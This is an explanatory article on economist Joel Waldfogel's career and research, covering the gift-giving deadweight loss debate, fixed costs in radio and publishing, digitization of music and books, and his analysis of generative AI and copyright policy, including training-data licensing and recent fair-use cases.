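# Joel Waldfogel: career, books and research on generative AI

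## Who is Joel Waldfogel, and what did the study of Christmas gifts claim?

Joel Waldfogel is an American economist at the University of Minnesota's Carlson School of Management. Waldfogel works in industrial organization, the study of how firms compete and which products markets supply, and mostly researches cultural markets such as radio, newspapers, recorded music, films and books. Outside the profession, Waldfogel is best known for arguing, in a nine-page 1993 paper, that Christmas presents waste billions of dollars a year because the recipients would have chosen something else.

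Waldfogel's research on artificial intelligence grew out of earlier work on media. Cheap recording software and self-publishing had let far more people make songs and books, and Waldfogel had spent about a decade measuring whether audiences benefited. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that produce text, such as the one behind ChatGPT, were an obvious next case. New book releases tripled between 2022 and 2025, according to Waldfogel's abstract for a 2026 talk in the *AImpact Center Seminar Series* at the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences.

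### From courtrooms to radio stations

Joel Waldfogel earned a BA in economics from Brandeis University in 1984, worked as an economist at F.W. Dodge/Data Resources in Massachusetts from 1985 to 1987, and received a PhD from Stanford University in 1990, according to a curriculum vitae updated in January 2026 (Waldfogel, 2026). The thesis was on the economics of criminal sentencing. John Shoven supervised it, according to RePEc Genealogy, a database of who advised whom in economics. Waldfogel joined Yale's economics department as an assistant professor in 1990 and became an associate professor in 1995.

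Waldfogel moved to the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in 1997, became a full professor there in 2001 and the Joel S. Ehrenkranz Family Professor in 2003, and chaired the Business and Public Policy Department from January 2006 to June 2009. Since 2010 Waldfogel has held the Frederick R. Kappel Chair in Applied Economics at the University of Minnesota, and from 2017 to 2023 was also the Carlson School's associate dean for MBA and MS programs. Waldfogel has been affiliated since 1993 with the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), through which many American economists circulate their working papers, first in its law and economics program and, from 2002, also in industrial organization.

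Waldfogel's earliest research was on law. In a 1993 paper, he treated prison sentences as a kind of tax and examined whether they were just or efficient. He tested for race discrimination in bail setting with Ian Ayres (1994) and measured how a conviction affected the job prospects of young British offenders with Daniel Nagin (1995). In other papers from those years, he studied fines and prison terms for federal fraud, and how the selection of cases for trial affects how often plaintiffs win.

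Waldfogel had turned to media by April 1996, when he and Steven Berry, a Yale colleague, released a working paper on radio called "Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting". Two terms in it matter for nearly all his later work. A *fixed cost* is the cost of making a product at all, however many people then use it. A radio station, for example, needs a transmitter, a studio and some staff whether ten people listen or a million. *Entry* is the arrival of a new product or firm in a market, in this case a new station. A station will enter only if it expects enough revenue to cover its fixed cost. But free entry can be wasteful, because a new station that mostly takes listeners from existing ones adds another fixed cost and little benefit for the audience. Fixed costs are also central to his books *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007), about people whose tastes too few others share,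 and *Digital Renaissance* (2018), about what happened when those costs fell.

Just before turning to AI, Waldfogel worked on copyright, joining the US Copyright Office on June 7, 2021 as its Abraham L. Kaminstein Scholar, a residency for outside academics doing independent research there. The Office expected the stay to finish at the end of that year, according to *Copyright Office Announces Appointment of Joel Waldfogel as Kaminstein Scholar* (2021), but Waldfogel lists it as lasting until June 2022. The main product was a study of who registers copyrights, drawing on roughly 20 million records. Women made up 27.9 percent of authors for works registered in 1978 and 38.5 percent in 2020, as the Office reported in *Copyright Office Releases Report on Women in the Copyright System* (2022). In nearly every category, women were still a smaller share of registrants than of people working in the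 matching occupation. In August 2024, Waldfogel interviewed Shira Perlmutter, then head of the Office, on stage in Aspen for the Technology Policy Institute's *AI & Copyright Policy* (2024).

### The deadweight loss of Christmas

The gift paper dates from Waldfogel's years at Yale. It is not about media, but it measures value the same way he later did for songs and books, and gifts are an easy example for learning the method.

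Say you buy a pair of boots for $50 and would have paid as much as $70. The $20 difference is your *consumer surplus*, the most you would have paid minus what you did pay. Now say an aunt spends $50 on a sweater for a nephew who would have paid at most $40 for it. If she had given him $50 in cash, he could have bought something worth at least $50 to him, and a shop would still have made a $50 sale. Economists call the missing $10 a *deadweight loss*, value that is lost rather than passed to someone else.

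In standard theory, then, a giver can do no better than buy exactly what the recipient would have bought anyway, and cash does that automatically. In *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas*, Waldfogel (1993) allowed for one exception, when the giver knows of something the recipient has never come across. Such a gift can be worth more to the recipient than it cost. Whether gifts create or destroy value on average therefore has to be measured.

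Waldfogel measured it with two surveys of Yale undergraduates. In January 1993, 86 students in an intermediate microeconomics course estimated what their families and friends had spent on all their holiday presents. They then stated how much they would be willing to pay for the presents if they did not already own them, "apart from any sentimental value of the items". The second survey, that March, covered each gift separately. Fifty-eight students gave usable answers about 278 gifts. For each one, they named the sum of money that would leave them "indifferent between the gift and the cash", again excluding sentimental value. Students who had exchanged a gift valued whatever they got for it, so the figures already account for exchanges.

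The two surveys worded the question differently because people tend to demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. The first question should therefore overstate the loss, and the second should understate it. On the first survey, the average student estimated that the presents cost $438 and would have paid $313 for them. The ratio of value to price, averaged across students, was 66 percent, a loss of about a third. On the second survey, the average student estimated the cost at $509 and the value at $462, and non-cash gifts were worth an average of 84 percent of their price. Waldfogel concluded that giving destroys between a tenth and a third of the value of holiday gifts.

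The second survey also recorded who gave what:

| Giver | Non-cash gifts | Average value as share of price | Share of gifts given as cash or certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 31 | 98.8% | 6.1% |
| Significant other | 8 | 91.7% | 0% |
| Parents | 113 | 86.5% | 9.6% |
| Sibling | 49 | 86.2% | 5.8% |
| Aunt or uncle | 24 | 64.4% | 14.3% |
| Grandparent | 15 | 62.9% | 42.3% |
| All | 246 | 83.9% | 11.5% |

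Older and more distant relatives chose the worst gifts and were also the most likely to give money instead. Waldfogel took this as a sign that givers have some idea of their own limits. The ranking of givers is unreliable because several of its averages are based on only a handful of gifts. Friends rank first because of two gifts that recipients valued at more than three times the price. Without those two, the friends' average drops below 85 percent, roughly level with parents and siblings.

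Americans spent about $38 billion on holiday gifts in 1992, by one estimate, so a loss of a tenth to a third would come to between $4 billion and $13 billion. Applying percentages from Yale students to the whole country is a big step, since family income averaged $143,000 among the students who reported it. Waldfogel defended it by pointing out that the loss did not vary with family income within the sample and was at least 10 percent in every price range. He also compared gifts with in-kind government aid. In a 1977 study, Eugene Smolensky and colleagues had estimated the losses on public housing, Medicare and Medicaid at 9 to 39 percent under one set of assumptions, which is similar to the range for gifts.

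### The fight over the number

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published the first challenge in the same journal three years later. Principe and Eisenhauer recount the dispute in *Gift-giving and deadweight loss* (2009). Solnick and Hemenway polled graduate students and staff at Harvard, along with members of the public, and found that recipients valued their gifts at 214 percent of the price on average. The median was only 111 percent, according to the American Economic Association's *Did holiday gift giving just create a multi-billion-dollar loss for the economy?* (2015), so a minority of highly valued gifts pulled the average up, but even the median was a gain. The critics also suspected that economics students had lowered their answers to fit the theory they were learning.

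Waldfogel replied that Solnick and Hemenway had asked each respondent about only three gifts, which invites people to list their favorites, and had used only the type of question that produces high values. He added that respondents might have included sentimental value despite the instructions. His own new survey found an average valuation of 92.9 percent, a loss of about 7 percent. In 2000, Bradley Ruffle and Orit Tykocinski supported part of his reply. They found that asking what sum would make people "equally happy", as Solnick and Hemenway had, was enough by itself to produce higher valuations than Waldfogel's term "indifferent".

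John List and Jason Shogren's result was a bigger problem for Waldfogel because it did not rely on hypothetical questions. In 1998 they had 36 undergraduates at the University of Central Florida bring in presents they had received and name prices for them in an auction, where the researchers bought some of the gifts. Measured this way, gifts were worth 121 to 135 percent of what they had cost. Part of the excess may be due to the endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue what one already owns. That effect should also raise the prices people set on things they bought themselves, but the auction included no such items for comparison.

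Waldfogel (2004), in *Does Consumer Irrationality Trump Consumer Sovereignty?*, added that comparison and criticized all the earlier studies, including the 1993 paper, for treating price as the break-even point. People often buy things that are worth more to them than the price, like the boots above, so the things they choose for themselves should be worth, on average, more than 100 percent of the price. A gift valued at exactly its price could therefore still be a poor use of the money.

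The new survey covered 202 students at Pennsylvania, Michigan State and Chicago, who valued 1,044 gifts and 538 of their own recent purchases at "the minimum amount you would require to give up the item". Per dollar spent, they valued their own purchases about 18 percent more than the gifts. When Waldfogel compared only items of the same sort that one person had both bought and received, the gap shrank to 11.6 percent. Any wording that inflates answers should inflate them for both gifts and purchases, so this comparison is the best evidence Waldfogel has. Grandparents, who ranked near the bottom in 1993, were no longer clearly worse at choosing than the students.

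Later estimates using the original measure, which compares a gift's value with its price, have settled well below the one-third loss at the top of the 1993 range. In a 2002 paper, Waldfogel estimated the loss at 5.6 percent, using students at four universities. Principe and Eisenhauer had 105 students near Niagara Falls look up the actual prices of their presents, in case earlier respondents had guessed badly. The guesses were accurate on average, and the loss was between 7.7 and 10 percent. No category of gift showed a statistically significant gain.

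### Scroogenomics and the case for giving

*Scroogenomics: Why You Shouldn't Buy Presents for the Holidays* came out in November 2009 and took the argument to general readers. Waldfogel now put the waste at about $12 billion a year in the United States and $25 billion worldwide, and called gift-buying a "terrible way to allocate resources". The book was not a plea to give nothing. Cash is awkward between many people, and Waldfogel recommended gift cards as a compromise, since they show some thought about the recipient's tastes but leave the choice open. (Waldfogel's curriculum vitae lists a seat since 2010 on the board of advisers of Tango Card, a gift-card company.)

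The evidence for that advice is weak. In the Niagara Falls survey, recipients valued gift cards at over 14 percent less than their cost, nearly double the loss on ordinary presents. Cards tie the holder to one shop, and at the time many carried fees or expired. Jennifer Offenberg found in 2007 that people resold cards on eBay for 15 percent less than their cost, though people who sell a card are presumably those it suits least.

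Another objection is that all these surveys leave out the giver. Bet On It's *Gifts, Efficiency, and Social Desirability Bias* points out that the aunt could have sent $50 but chose the sweater, so by the logic economists apply to any other purchase, she must have preferred giving the sweater. Most economists seem to take this side. In a 2013 poll of prominent American economists, 54 percent rejected the statement that specific presents are inefficient compared with cash, and only 17 percent agreed. Carl Shapiro of Berkeley answered "Balderdash", as Chicago Booth's *Economists agree it's the thought that counts* reported.

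Waldfogel anticipated this point in a footnote to the 1993 paper. He granted that giving may please the giver, but argued that there is still a loss if another present, at the same cost and just as enjoyable to give, would have suited the recipient better. The logic is sound, but the surveys didn't measure givers' enjoyment, so they can't show how large the remaining loss is. The 2004 paper is franker about this limit, stating that "our results say little about the overall efficiency of gift-giving".

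Waldfogel told respondents to ignore sentimental value. The psychologists Yang and Galak followed people for 45 days after Christmas 2012, in a study described in The Wall Street Journal's *What Economists Fail to See in the Act of Gift-Giving* (2016). Over those weeks, people's pleasure in things they had bought for themselves faded, but their pleasure in gifts did not. They also wanted proportionally more money to part with the gifts. Waldfogel's question isolates how well a present matches its owner's tastes, as a test of consumer choice needs to do. But if the nephew keeps a sweater because his aunt picked it out, it is worth more to him than the $40 he would write on the form.

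## How do production costs decide which music, news and books people get?

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman argued that markets avoid a problem with voting. If a town votes on one tie color for everybody, the losers have to wear a color they dislike, but in a shop each person can buy the color they want. In *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007), Waldfogel replied that this is true only of some products. Where fixed costs are high and tastes differ between groups, a product exists only if enough people want it, so people with unusual tastes can go without, much as they would after losing a vote.

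Suppose a radio station costs $100 a day to run and earns $2 a day in advertising for each listener, so it needs 50 listeners to break even. In a town where 80 people want country music and 40 want jazz, a country station earns $160 a day and stays on the air. A jazz station would earn only $80, so nobody starts one. The jazz fans will get a station once there are more than 50 of them, regardless of how many country fans move in.

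Waldfogel calls this a *preference externality*, the effect of other people's tastes on which products are available to you. Jazz fans in the example help each other but not country fans. The effect can also be harmful. Suppose 60 people keep a jazz station going, but 30 of them prefer blues and listen to jazz only because the town has no blues station. If 30 more blues fans arrive, a blues station can open with 60 listeners. The jazz station then closes because it has only 30 listeners left, so the arrival of more blues fans leaves the people who like only jazz without a station.

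### Black and white radio audiences

In *Preference Externalities*, Waldfogel (1999) made the same argument using an example of apple and banana sellers, then looked for the effect in 246 American radio markets. The data covered nearly 6,000 stations in 1997. For 100 of the markets, the data also included the numbers of Black and non-Black listeners (the study calls the latter white) in an average quarter-hour.

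Formats with a mostly Black audience attracted 61 percent of Black listeners and about 3 percent of white listeners. About 72 percent of listeners would have had to switch formats for both groups to have the same mix. This separation was close to that between Black and white residents across neighborhoods in large northern cities.

Waldfogel then compared cities with larger and smaller populations of each group. An additional million Black residents was associated with about seven more stations aimed at Black listeners and a share of Black people listening that was about 3 percentage points higher, where the average was 18 percent. A million is a large difference, since these markets had 190,000 Black residents on average. An additional million white residents was associated with four or five more stations aimed at white listeners and a share of white people listening that was 0.4 percentage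 points higher. Neither group listened significantly more where the other group was larger.

Waldfogel also found signs of harm across groups. An additional million Black residents was associated with about 13 fewer stations aimed at white listeners. He attributes this to Black-targeted stations drawing away part of the audience that supported white-targeted ones. In cities without a Black-targeted station, all Black listeners listen to white-targeted stations, but in cities with four or more Black-targeted stations, only a third do. White listening hardly fell, because every market had at least seven white-targeted stations. All these figures come from comparing different cities in a single year. Waldfogel adjusted for region and for how many people drove to work, but cities with large Black populations may differ in other ways that affect radio.

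Newspapers are a harsher case, because a typical American city has many radio stations but only one major daily paper. Lisa George and Waldfogel studied newspaper markets in a 2000 working paper. According to an article on the book in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, Black residents were less likely to subscribe in cities with larger white populations, where the paper was aimed more at white readers. The smaller group still gets a paper, but it suits them less because it caters to the larger group's tastes.

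### Too many stations and too few

Another of Waldfogel's radio studies, *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* (1999), seems to point the opposite way. Berry and Waldfogel asked whether American cities had too many stations. They estimated how total listening and advertising revenue grow as stations enter, and inferred what a station costs by assuming that stations keep entering until the next one would lose money. Considering only the interests of stations and advertisers, they found about three times as many stations as there should have been, and waste from stations taking each other's listeners equal to 45 percent of the industry's revenue.

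That calculation leaves out the listeners, who get the programs free. Advertisers paid about 4.5 cents for each hour that one person listened (Berry and Waldfogel 1996, the working-paper version). If the extra programming was worth about three times that to listeners, or roughly 14 cents an hour, then the number of stations was about right. That value is easy to believe, so the study is weak evidence that the country had too much radio overall.

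A market can also have too many stations for one group and too few for another. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, give an example with a majority of 1,000 people and a minority of 500. A station costs 100 and earns 1 per listener. The first station aimed at a group attracts a quarter of its members, and each additional station attracts half as many new listeners as the one before. Stations aimed at the same group split its audience equally. The majority ends up with four stations and the minority with one. The majority's fourth station adds only about 31 new listeners. A second minority station would add about 62 for the same cost, but nobody opens it because two stations sharing that audience would both lose money.

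Anyone planning fairly for both groups would give the smaller one fewer stations, so the minority having fewer doesn't show that the market is biased. A better test is how many new listeners the last station for each group brings in. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel applied this test to 127 markets in 2005 and found that stations had entered as if a white listener counted for two to three times as much as a Black one. In a separate set of 83 markets, a non-Hispanic listener counted for 1.5 to 2 times as much as a Hispanic one. Fixed costs and different tastes are enough to cause these gaps, even if nobody dislikes either group.

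### Is it really tyranny?

Many economists thought Waldfogel's argument was correct but overstated. The economist Peter Klein heard Waldfogel present the book and objected to its title in *Waldfogel's "Tyranny of the Market"* (2007). Klein argued that governments make people pay taxes for things whether they want them or not, whereas nobody makes jazz fans pay for country music. He wrote that the missing jazz station is only a deal that never happened. He added that fixed costs can change, and that businesses have good reason to reduce them or spread them over more customers. Satellite and internet radio were already doing so by gathering small audiences from all over the country. The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar complaint about radio in his Marginal Revolution review, *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007), but called the book the best non-technical treatment of how fixed costs limit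 variety.

Waldfogel had already accepted part of this, suggesting at the end of the 1999 paper that satellite and internet radio could help people whose tastes differ from their neighbors'. But Waldfogel told Knowledge at Wharton that a larger market does not help everyone. Films are expensive even for a worldwide audience, so Hollywood has leaned toward action movies, which sell well abroad, and Americans who prefer dialogue-heavy dramas have lost out. Klein's distinction also fits the missing jazz station better than the newspapers. Black readers in a mostly white city have a paper that suits them less than it would if they had different neighbors, so their disadvantage is more than a deal that never happened.

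The book is weaker on remedies. Waldfogel proposed mild measures, such as subsidies for public radio and for flights to small towns. According to Klein, Waldfogel admitted when challenged that it is hard to judge whether even these do more good than harm, because nobody can observe people's preferences directly.

### What happened to music after Napster

Klein's point that fixed costs can fall is close to the subject of *Digital Renaissance* (2018). Napster, which let people copy each other's music files for free, appeared in 1999. Aguiar and Waldfogel report in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (2018) that worldwide revenue from recorded music later fell by 70 percent. In the usual economic case for copyright, such a fall is alarming because record labels will not pay to make albums if they cannot earn the money back.

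The cost of making albums was falling too. Bringing one to market had traditionally cost roughly a million dollars, according to *Intellectual Property and Creative Machines* (de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel, 2024). Musicians could now record with cheap software, even on a phone, and distribute their music through iTunes and later Spotify. The number of new music releases tripled between 2000 and 2008.

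A count of releases cannot show whether listeners gained, since the additional music might have been bad. Waldfogel (2012), in *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products*, therefore built three measures of how good each year's music was. The first counted how much music from each year appeared on critics' retrospective lists, such as rankings of a decade's best albums. The other two used sales and radio airplay. Most songs sell less and get less airplay as they age, so Waldfogel looked for years whose music sold or was played unusually often for its age. In these two measures, and in most of Waldfogel's later work, a product's "quality" means its appeal to consumers, inferred from how much they use it.

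None of the three measures showed a decline after Napster, and the two based on sales and airplay suggested that music had improved. The rough agreement between critics and ordinary listeners helps, since critics' lists reflect the tastes of a small group and sales reflect marketing as well as appeal. Still, the measures can't show whether music might have improved even more if costs had fallen without piracy.

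Waldfogel (2015), in *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products*, examined data on music released between 1980 and 2010 and found that small independent labels and new artists made up a growing share of the best-selling new music. Many of these records might never have come out when production costs were higher.

### Why it helps that nobody can pick the hits

Waldfogel explains that last finding by *unpredictable quality*, meaning that nobody can tell before release which songs, films or books will appeal to people. Only about one new film in ten succeeds commercially, and the rates for books and music are similar. If record labels could predict what would appeal, they would have been releasing the most promising music all along, and cheaper production would only have let in the music they had rightly turned down.

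Suppose an album costs 10 to make, and labels know exactly what each album will be worth. They release every album worth more than 10. If the cost then falls to 5, they also release the albums worth between 5 and 10, including one worth 6. That album covers its cost, but every album already on sale is better, so it adds little for listeners.

Now suppose labels can only guess which albums will succeed. One album has a 10 percent chance of being worth 60 and is otherwise worth nothing. On average it is also worth 6, so a label will release it if the cost is 5 but not if the cost is 10. At the lower cost, ten albums like this cost 50 in total and produce one hit on average. Their average total value is 60, the same as that of ten albums that are each sure to be worth 6. But listeners can ignore the failures, and the hit may be better than anything they had before, whereas ten more albums worth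 6 would give most of them nothing they would choose over their current favorites.

Luis Aguiar and Waldfogel tried to measure how much this matters. They used sales of digital songs in the United States, Canada and 15 European countries to estimate how strongly each song appealed to buyers and how readily buyers switched between songs. They then forecast each new American song's appeal from things a label could know before release, such as the artist's past sales, age and genre, and the label releasing the song. The forecast accounted for only about a third of the variation in the songs' appeal.

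Next, they imagined that costs had never fallen and only a third of the songs released in 2011 had come out. If labels could see the future, they would have released the songs that turned out to be the most popular, but if they had to rely on the forecast, they would have chosen the songs that looked most promising and missed some of the eventual hits. The table gives the estimated American gain in 2011 from having the other two-thirds, scaled up to all recorded music sales. Overall welfare here means consumer surplus plus revenue, minus the cost of making the songs.

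| What labels know before release | Gain in consumer surplus | Gain in overall welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly how popular each song will be | $0.51 million | $6.20 million |
| Only the forecast | $10.09 million | $71.72 million |

Consumers gain nearly 20 times as much when labels can only forecast a product's success as when they know it in advance. The smaller gain corresponds to the usual meaning of the "long tail", the benefit of online shops having room for obscure products as well as popular ones. Aguiar and Waldfogel concluded that the internet had probably done more good by allowing new products to be made than by giving them shelf space.

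The dollar amounts are tiny for an industry with $7 billion in American sales that year, partly because the calculation removes only songs from 2011 and leaves more than two million others to choose from. Counting the additional songs from every year since 2000 brings the gain to consumers to only about $43 million. The data also left out CDs and concerts, and Aguiar and Waldfogel trust the ratio more than the dollar figures.

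The ratio depends heavily on how well labels can predict success. When Aguiar and Waldfogel improved the forecast so that it accounted for 43 percent of the differences instead of 32, the ratio fell from nearly 20 to about 7.6. Real labels may well do better than the forecast, because they can listen to a song before they decide. Aguiar and Waldfogel make a good case that unpredictability raises the value of cheap production, but "20 times" is only one estimate from a wide range.

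### Self-published books

Self-publishing brought a similar change to books, since writers no longer needed a publisher to accept their work. *Storming the gatekeepers* (Waldfogel and Reimers, 2015) reports that the number of self-published titles grew by almost 300 percent after 2006 and overtook the number from traditional publishers. To find out whether people wanted these books, Waldfogel and Reimers searched bestseller lists for works that were originally self-published. They found none before 2011, but by 2013 such works made up a tenth of bestseller listings and about a tenth of estimated sales, and almost a third in romance. Publishers had rejected some of these books or never seen them, so this is fairly direct evidence that the old system missed books that many people would enjoy.

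Waldfogel and Reimers also estimated that readers were gaining $2 billion to $3 billion a year from lower book prices. That figure doesn't include any gain from the new titles. They had to estimate e-book sales because no systematic data existed.

Romance may be a special case. WYSO (2024) reported that romance readers buy more books than the average American and took to e-books quickly, and that many romance writers already knew their readers through early online communities. Established romance writers were also unusually willing to help newcomers.

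A surge in new titles can also make good books harder to find. *From Publishers to Self-Publishing* (2016) argues that the danger has shifted from too few books to readers being unable to tell which ones are good. The bestseller data only partly address this concern, because they show that readers found some good self-published books but would not include a good book that nobody found.

### What sales leave out

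Most of this evidence concerns what people bought, played or listened to, and popularity is a poor guide to artistic merit. A difficult novel with 2,000 devoted readers counts for less in these studies than a thriller that 200,000 people half enjoy. The critics' lists in the music study are the main exception, and they showed no decline, but they cover only music, and critics can list only records they have heard. Waldfogel's evidence supports the claim that consumers got more of what they wanted, but sales data cannot show whether the art got better.

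Measures of quality and consumer surplus also don't show whether creators can make a living. Listeners can be better off while most musicians earn less, and many musicians probably did earn less after revenue fell by 70 percent. For writers, the evidence is mixed. Peukert and Reimers (2018), in *Digital Disintermediation and Efficiency in the Market for Ideas*, studied more than 90,000 licensing deals for books and found that authors got better terms from publishers once they could self-publish, but these data leave out authors who didn't get a deal. Larson, in *Love in the Time of Self-Publishing*, drew on a large survey of romance writers and found that their median income rose by 73 percent as e-books spread, while the median for other authors fell by 40 percent.

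## What did Waldfogel expect generative AI to do to creative work and copyright?

In a paper for a May 2024 conference in Washington, Waldfogel, de Rassenfosse and their colleagues considered two ways generative AI might affect creative work. It might follow the pattern of music after Napster, when revenue collapsed but musicians kept releasing more songs because making them also got cheaper. Or it might reduce creators' income without helping them much. ChatGPT was then about a year and a half old, and there was little evidence of its effect on sales of books, music or art, so the paper could only offer expectations. It ends with five questions for researchers and recommends no particular law.

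### Four things AI might do

Copyright lets creators charge more than a copy costs to make. That gives them a reason to create, but it also shuts out people who would have paid a lower price. Protection should be stronger when copying is easier, because others can then take a creator's revenue more easily, and it can be weaker when works are cheaper to create. De Rassenfosse and colleagues apply this reasoning to four possible effects of AI, which could all happen at once.

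Generative AI could amount to piracy. In the extreme case, an LLM would only reproduce passages from the books and articles in its training data, adding nothing and taking revenue from the writers. That would call for stronger copyright protection. But some users would never have bought the original, and copying sometimes leads people to it. Abhishek Nagaraj and Imke Reimers found in 2023 that Google Books, which made scanned books searchable, increased demand for those books in other forms.

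AI could also reduce the work of creating something, for example by turning a writer's bullet points into prose. On its own, this is a reason for weaker copyright protection, since a writer who spends less time on a book needs less revenue to make it worthwhile. Films complicate the argument, because a studio that spends millions filming a script needs to know that no rival can film the same one, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Easier creation can also lower the value of what people make. Papermaking machines turned paper from a luxury into a commodity, and the same could happen to text.

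Generative AI could also lead to new kinds of products. A search engine gives you a list of links, while an LLM can give you an organized answer, doing some of the work of an analyst and a writer. If people gain more from this than creators lose, it would be a mistake to let copyright owners block it. Whether those owners should get a share of the money is a separate question.

AI could also change the quality of creative works. If people like machine-made work as much as human work, and it costs far less, today's copyright may be stronger than necessary, because lawmakers designed it for works that are expensive to create. If people can still make things that machines can't, the law has to let them earn enough to do so.

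### Mediocre works and surprising ones

The paper bases its main prediction about AI on Waldfogel's argument about unpredictable quality. If AI produces predictably mediocre works, the benefits will be small, however many works it produces. If it helps people make works whose appeal nobody can forecast, some will be very good and the benefits could be large. De Rassenfosse and colleagues associate mediocre works with machines running "on autopilot", with little human input, and surprising ones with people who use AI to carry out their own ideas faster.

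Almost any outcome would fit one half of this prediction or the other. The prediction is still useful because it implies that researchers should look at the best AI works rather than the average one.

The paper also raises a worse possibility. Cheap recording software helped human musicians make more music, but AI might let a few people produce a great many works, and readers will buy only a limited number of books. Suppose readers spend a fifth of their book budget on AI novels they find good enough. They gain a little from the lower prices, but some human novelists can no longer make a living and stop writing, which leaves fewer books for readers who prefer human authors. There are also fewer experiments, and nobody can know which of the unwritten books would have been hits.

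This worry seems to conflict with an earlier passage, which gives autopilot works "little chance of diverting substantial interest from human-created fare". Both can be true if many writers barely break even, because a small loss of sales would then make some of them quit. The paper has no figures on how close writers are to quitting.

### Can anyone own what a machine writes?

In the United States, copyright covers only human authorship. The Copyright Office decides case by case whether a work is basically a person's, with the computer as a tool, or whether a machine conceived and carried out the creative part. Applicants must identify the parts that AI made, and can register the rest if it shows enough human authorship. The second part of the Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, kept the human authorship requirement.

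De Rassenfosse and colleagues argue that a blanket refusal to protect AI output almost certainly goes too far. It would make sense only if protection hardly ever did more good than harm, and they see no reason to expect that. A refusal may also lead people to use AI in ways that let them claim copyright, even when another method would work better. And it rewards them for hiding what the machine did, so policymakers can't learn how people use AI.

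The American rule protects the human parts of a work made partly with AI, so it is milder than a blanket refusal. But applicants can still hide their use of AI, because the Copyright Office relies on what they disclose. Suppose a copyright on an AI-written novel is worth $5,000 and the penalty for a false application is $50,000. Lying pays unless the chance of getting caught is above 10 percent. If nobody can tell AI text from human text, that chance is close to zero.

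The same reasoning about disclosure, without these numbers, appears in *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy*, which the Copyright Office released in February 2025. Brent Lutes, the Office's chief economist, edited the volume, and Waldfogel, Reimers and Jaffe were among its ten contributing authors. The group held its main meeting in January 2024, before the Washington conference, so the volume is not simply an update of the conference paper. It was meant to identify what economists still needed to find out, and the U.S. Copyright Office (2025) took no position on the ideas in it. Reimers and Waldfogel were the principal contributors to the chapter on AI works and displacement, but the chapter summarizes the whole group's discussions and may not match either economist's own views.

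The chapter gives a reason to doubt the conference paper's case for protecting AI works. A novelist might need $20,000 to make a book worth writing. Without copyright, rivals could sell copies for almost nothing, and the book might never be written. A novel that costs $20 to generate would probably be published even without copyright, so protection would mostly raise its price. The chapter leaves the question open because economists had barely studied the fixed costs of AI works.

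It also reaches no conclusion about jobs. When a singer uses an AI song instead of hiring a songwriter, a songwriter loses work, but AI also lets singers who could never have afforded a songwriter make a record. If AI halves the time it takes to write a script, studios need half as many writers for the same number of scripts. Writers as a group then get more work only if lower prices lead studios to order more than twice as many scripts.

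### Who should pay for training data?

Almost all AI models have learned partly from copyrighted works that developers copied without asking or paying. A fair price is hard to set because nobody can reliably tell how much any one book contributed to a model. Asking permission is also expensive. A developer that spent $50 reaching an agreement over each of ten million works would spend $500 million before paying for the works.

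De Rassenfosse and colleagues describe five ways of dealing with this. They offer them as illustrations of the trade-offs, not as proposals.

| Option | Who gains | Who loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free access for training | AI developers | Copyright owners | Takes away income that owners had reason to expect |
| Strict enforcement | Owners, if they can collect | Developers, some of whom could go bankrupt | Too many owners to deal with, and any of them can refuse |
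| Amnesty for past use, permission for new use | Developers, and creators who are still producing | Owners of older works | Past contributors get little or nothing |
| Blanket license set by law | Popular creators, and developers who want certainty | Most other owners, who would get very little | No correct way to divide the money |
| Leaving it to the market | Developers, for as long as nothing changes | Owners who can't negotiate a deal | Developers have a reason to be vague about what they used |

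Strict enforcement could be ruinous for developers because American law lets courts award damages without proof of actual harm. Developers would want to settle, but they would have to find and satisfy a huge number of copyright owners. An amnesty would avoid much of this difficulty. Developers can't work out how much each old book contributed to an existing model, but they can screen the works that go into the next one. They could also pay once into a fund for the owners of older works.

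A blanket license would resemble the one for streaming music, where services pay royalties to a central body that distributes them. AI developers would pay a percentage of revenue, so a start-up would owe nothing until it had revenue. The money could go to copyright owners in proportion to their works' sales. A popular novelist would then earn a lot, but someone who had posted hundreds of free articles online would get nothing.

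Whether the market can solve the problem may depend on the kind of AI. The paper cites a theoretical model by Joshua Gans in which bargaining works well when an AI system is specialized and needs a narrow set of data, but may fail when the system needs a broad range of data. In 2024, de Rassenfosse and colleagues saw little pressure for licensing deals. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, later argued in a court brief that a healthy market in training licenses already existed. The group has an interest in that conclusion, and deals with large publishers would not show that a self-published novelist can get one.

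Some creators don't want their work used to train generative AI at all, whatever it does to their income, so payment won't satisfy them. Neither free access nor a blanket license covering every work would respect their wishes. The paper suggests letting owners opt out of future training by adding a digital watermark to their work. This would be hard to enforce and wouldn't affect models that developers have already trained.

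### AI training in the courts

American law permits some copying without permission as *fair use*. The R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) lists the four factors courts weigh: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on its market.

Two federal judges in California applied this test to generative AI in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, which was approved in July 2026, according to Mills's *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026). Meta won the other case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, but both judges limited their rulings to the facts of their cases, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited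 AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026).

The first federal appeals court to consider AI training ruled against the AI company. ROSS Intelligence had used summaries of legal points from Westlaw, a legal research service, to train a competing search tool. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "an ordinary copyright case" and noted that ROSS's tool was not generative. It only returned passages from existing court decisions. The ruling therefore leaves open whether training LLMs is fair use.

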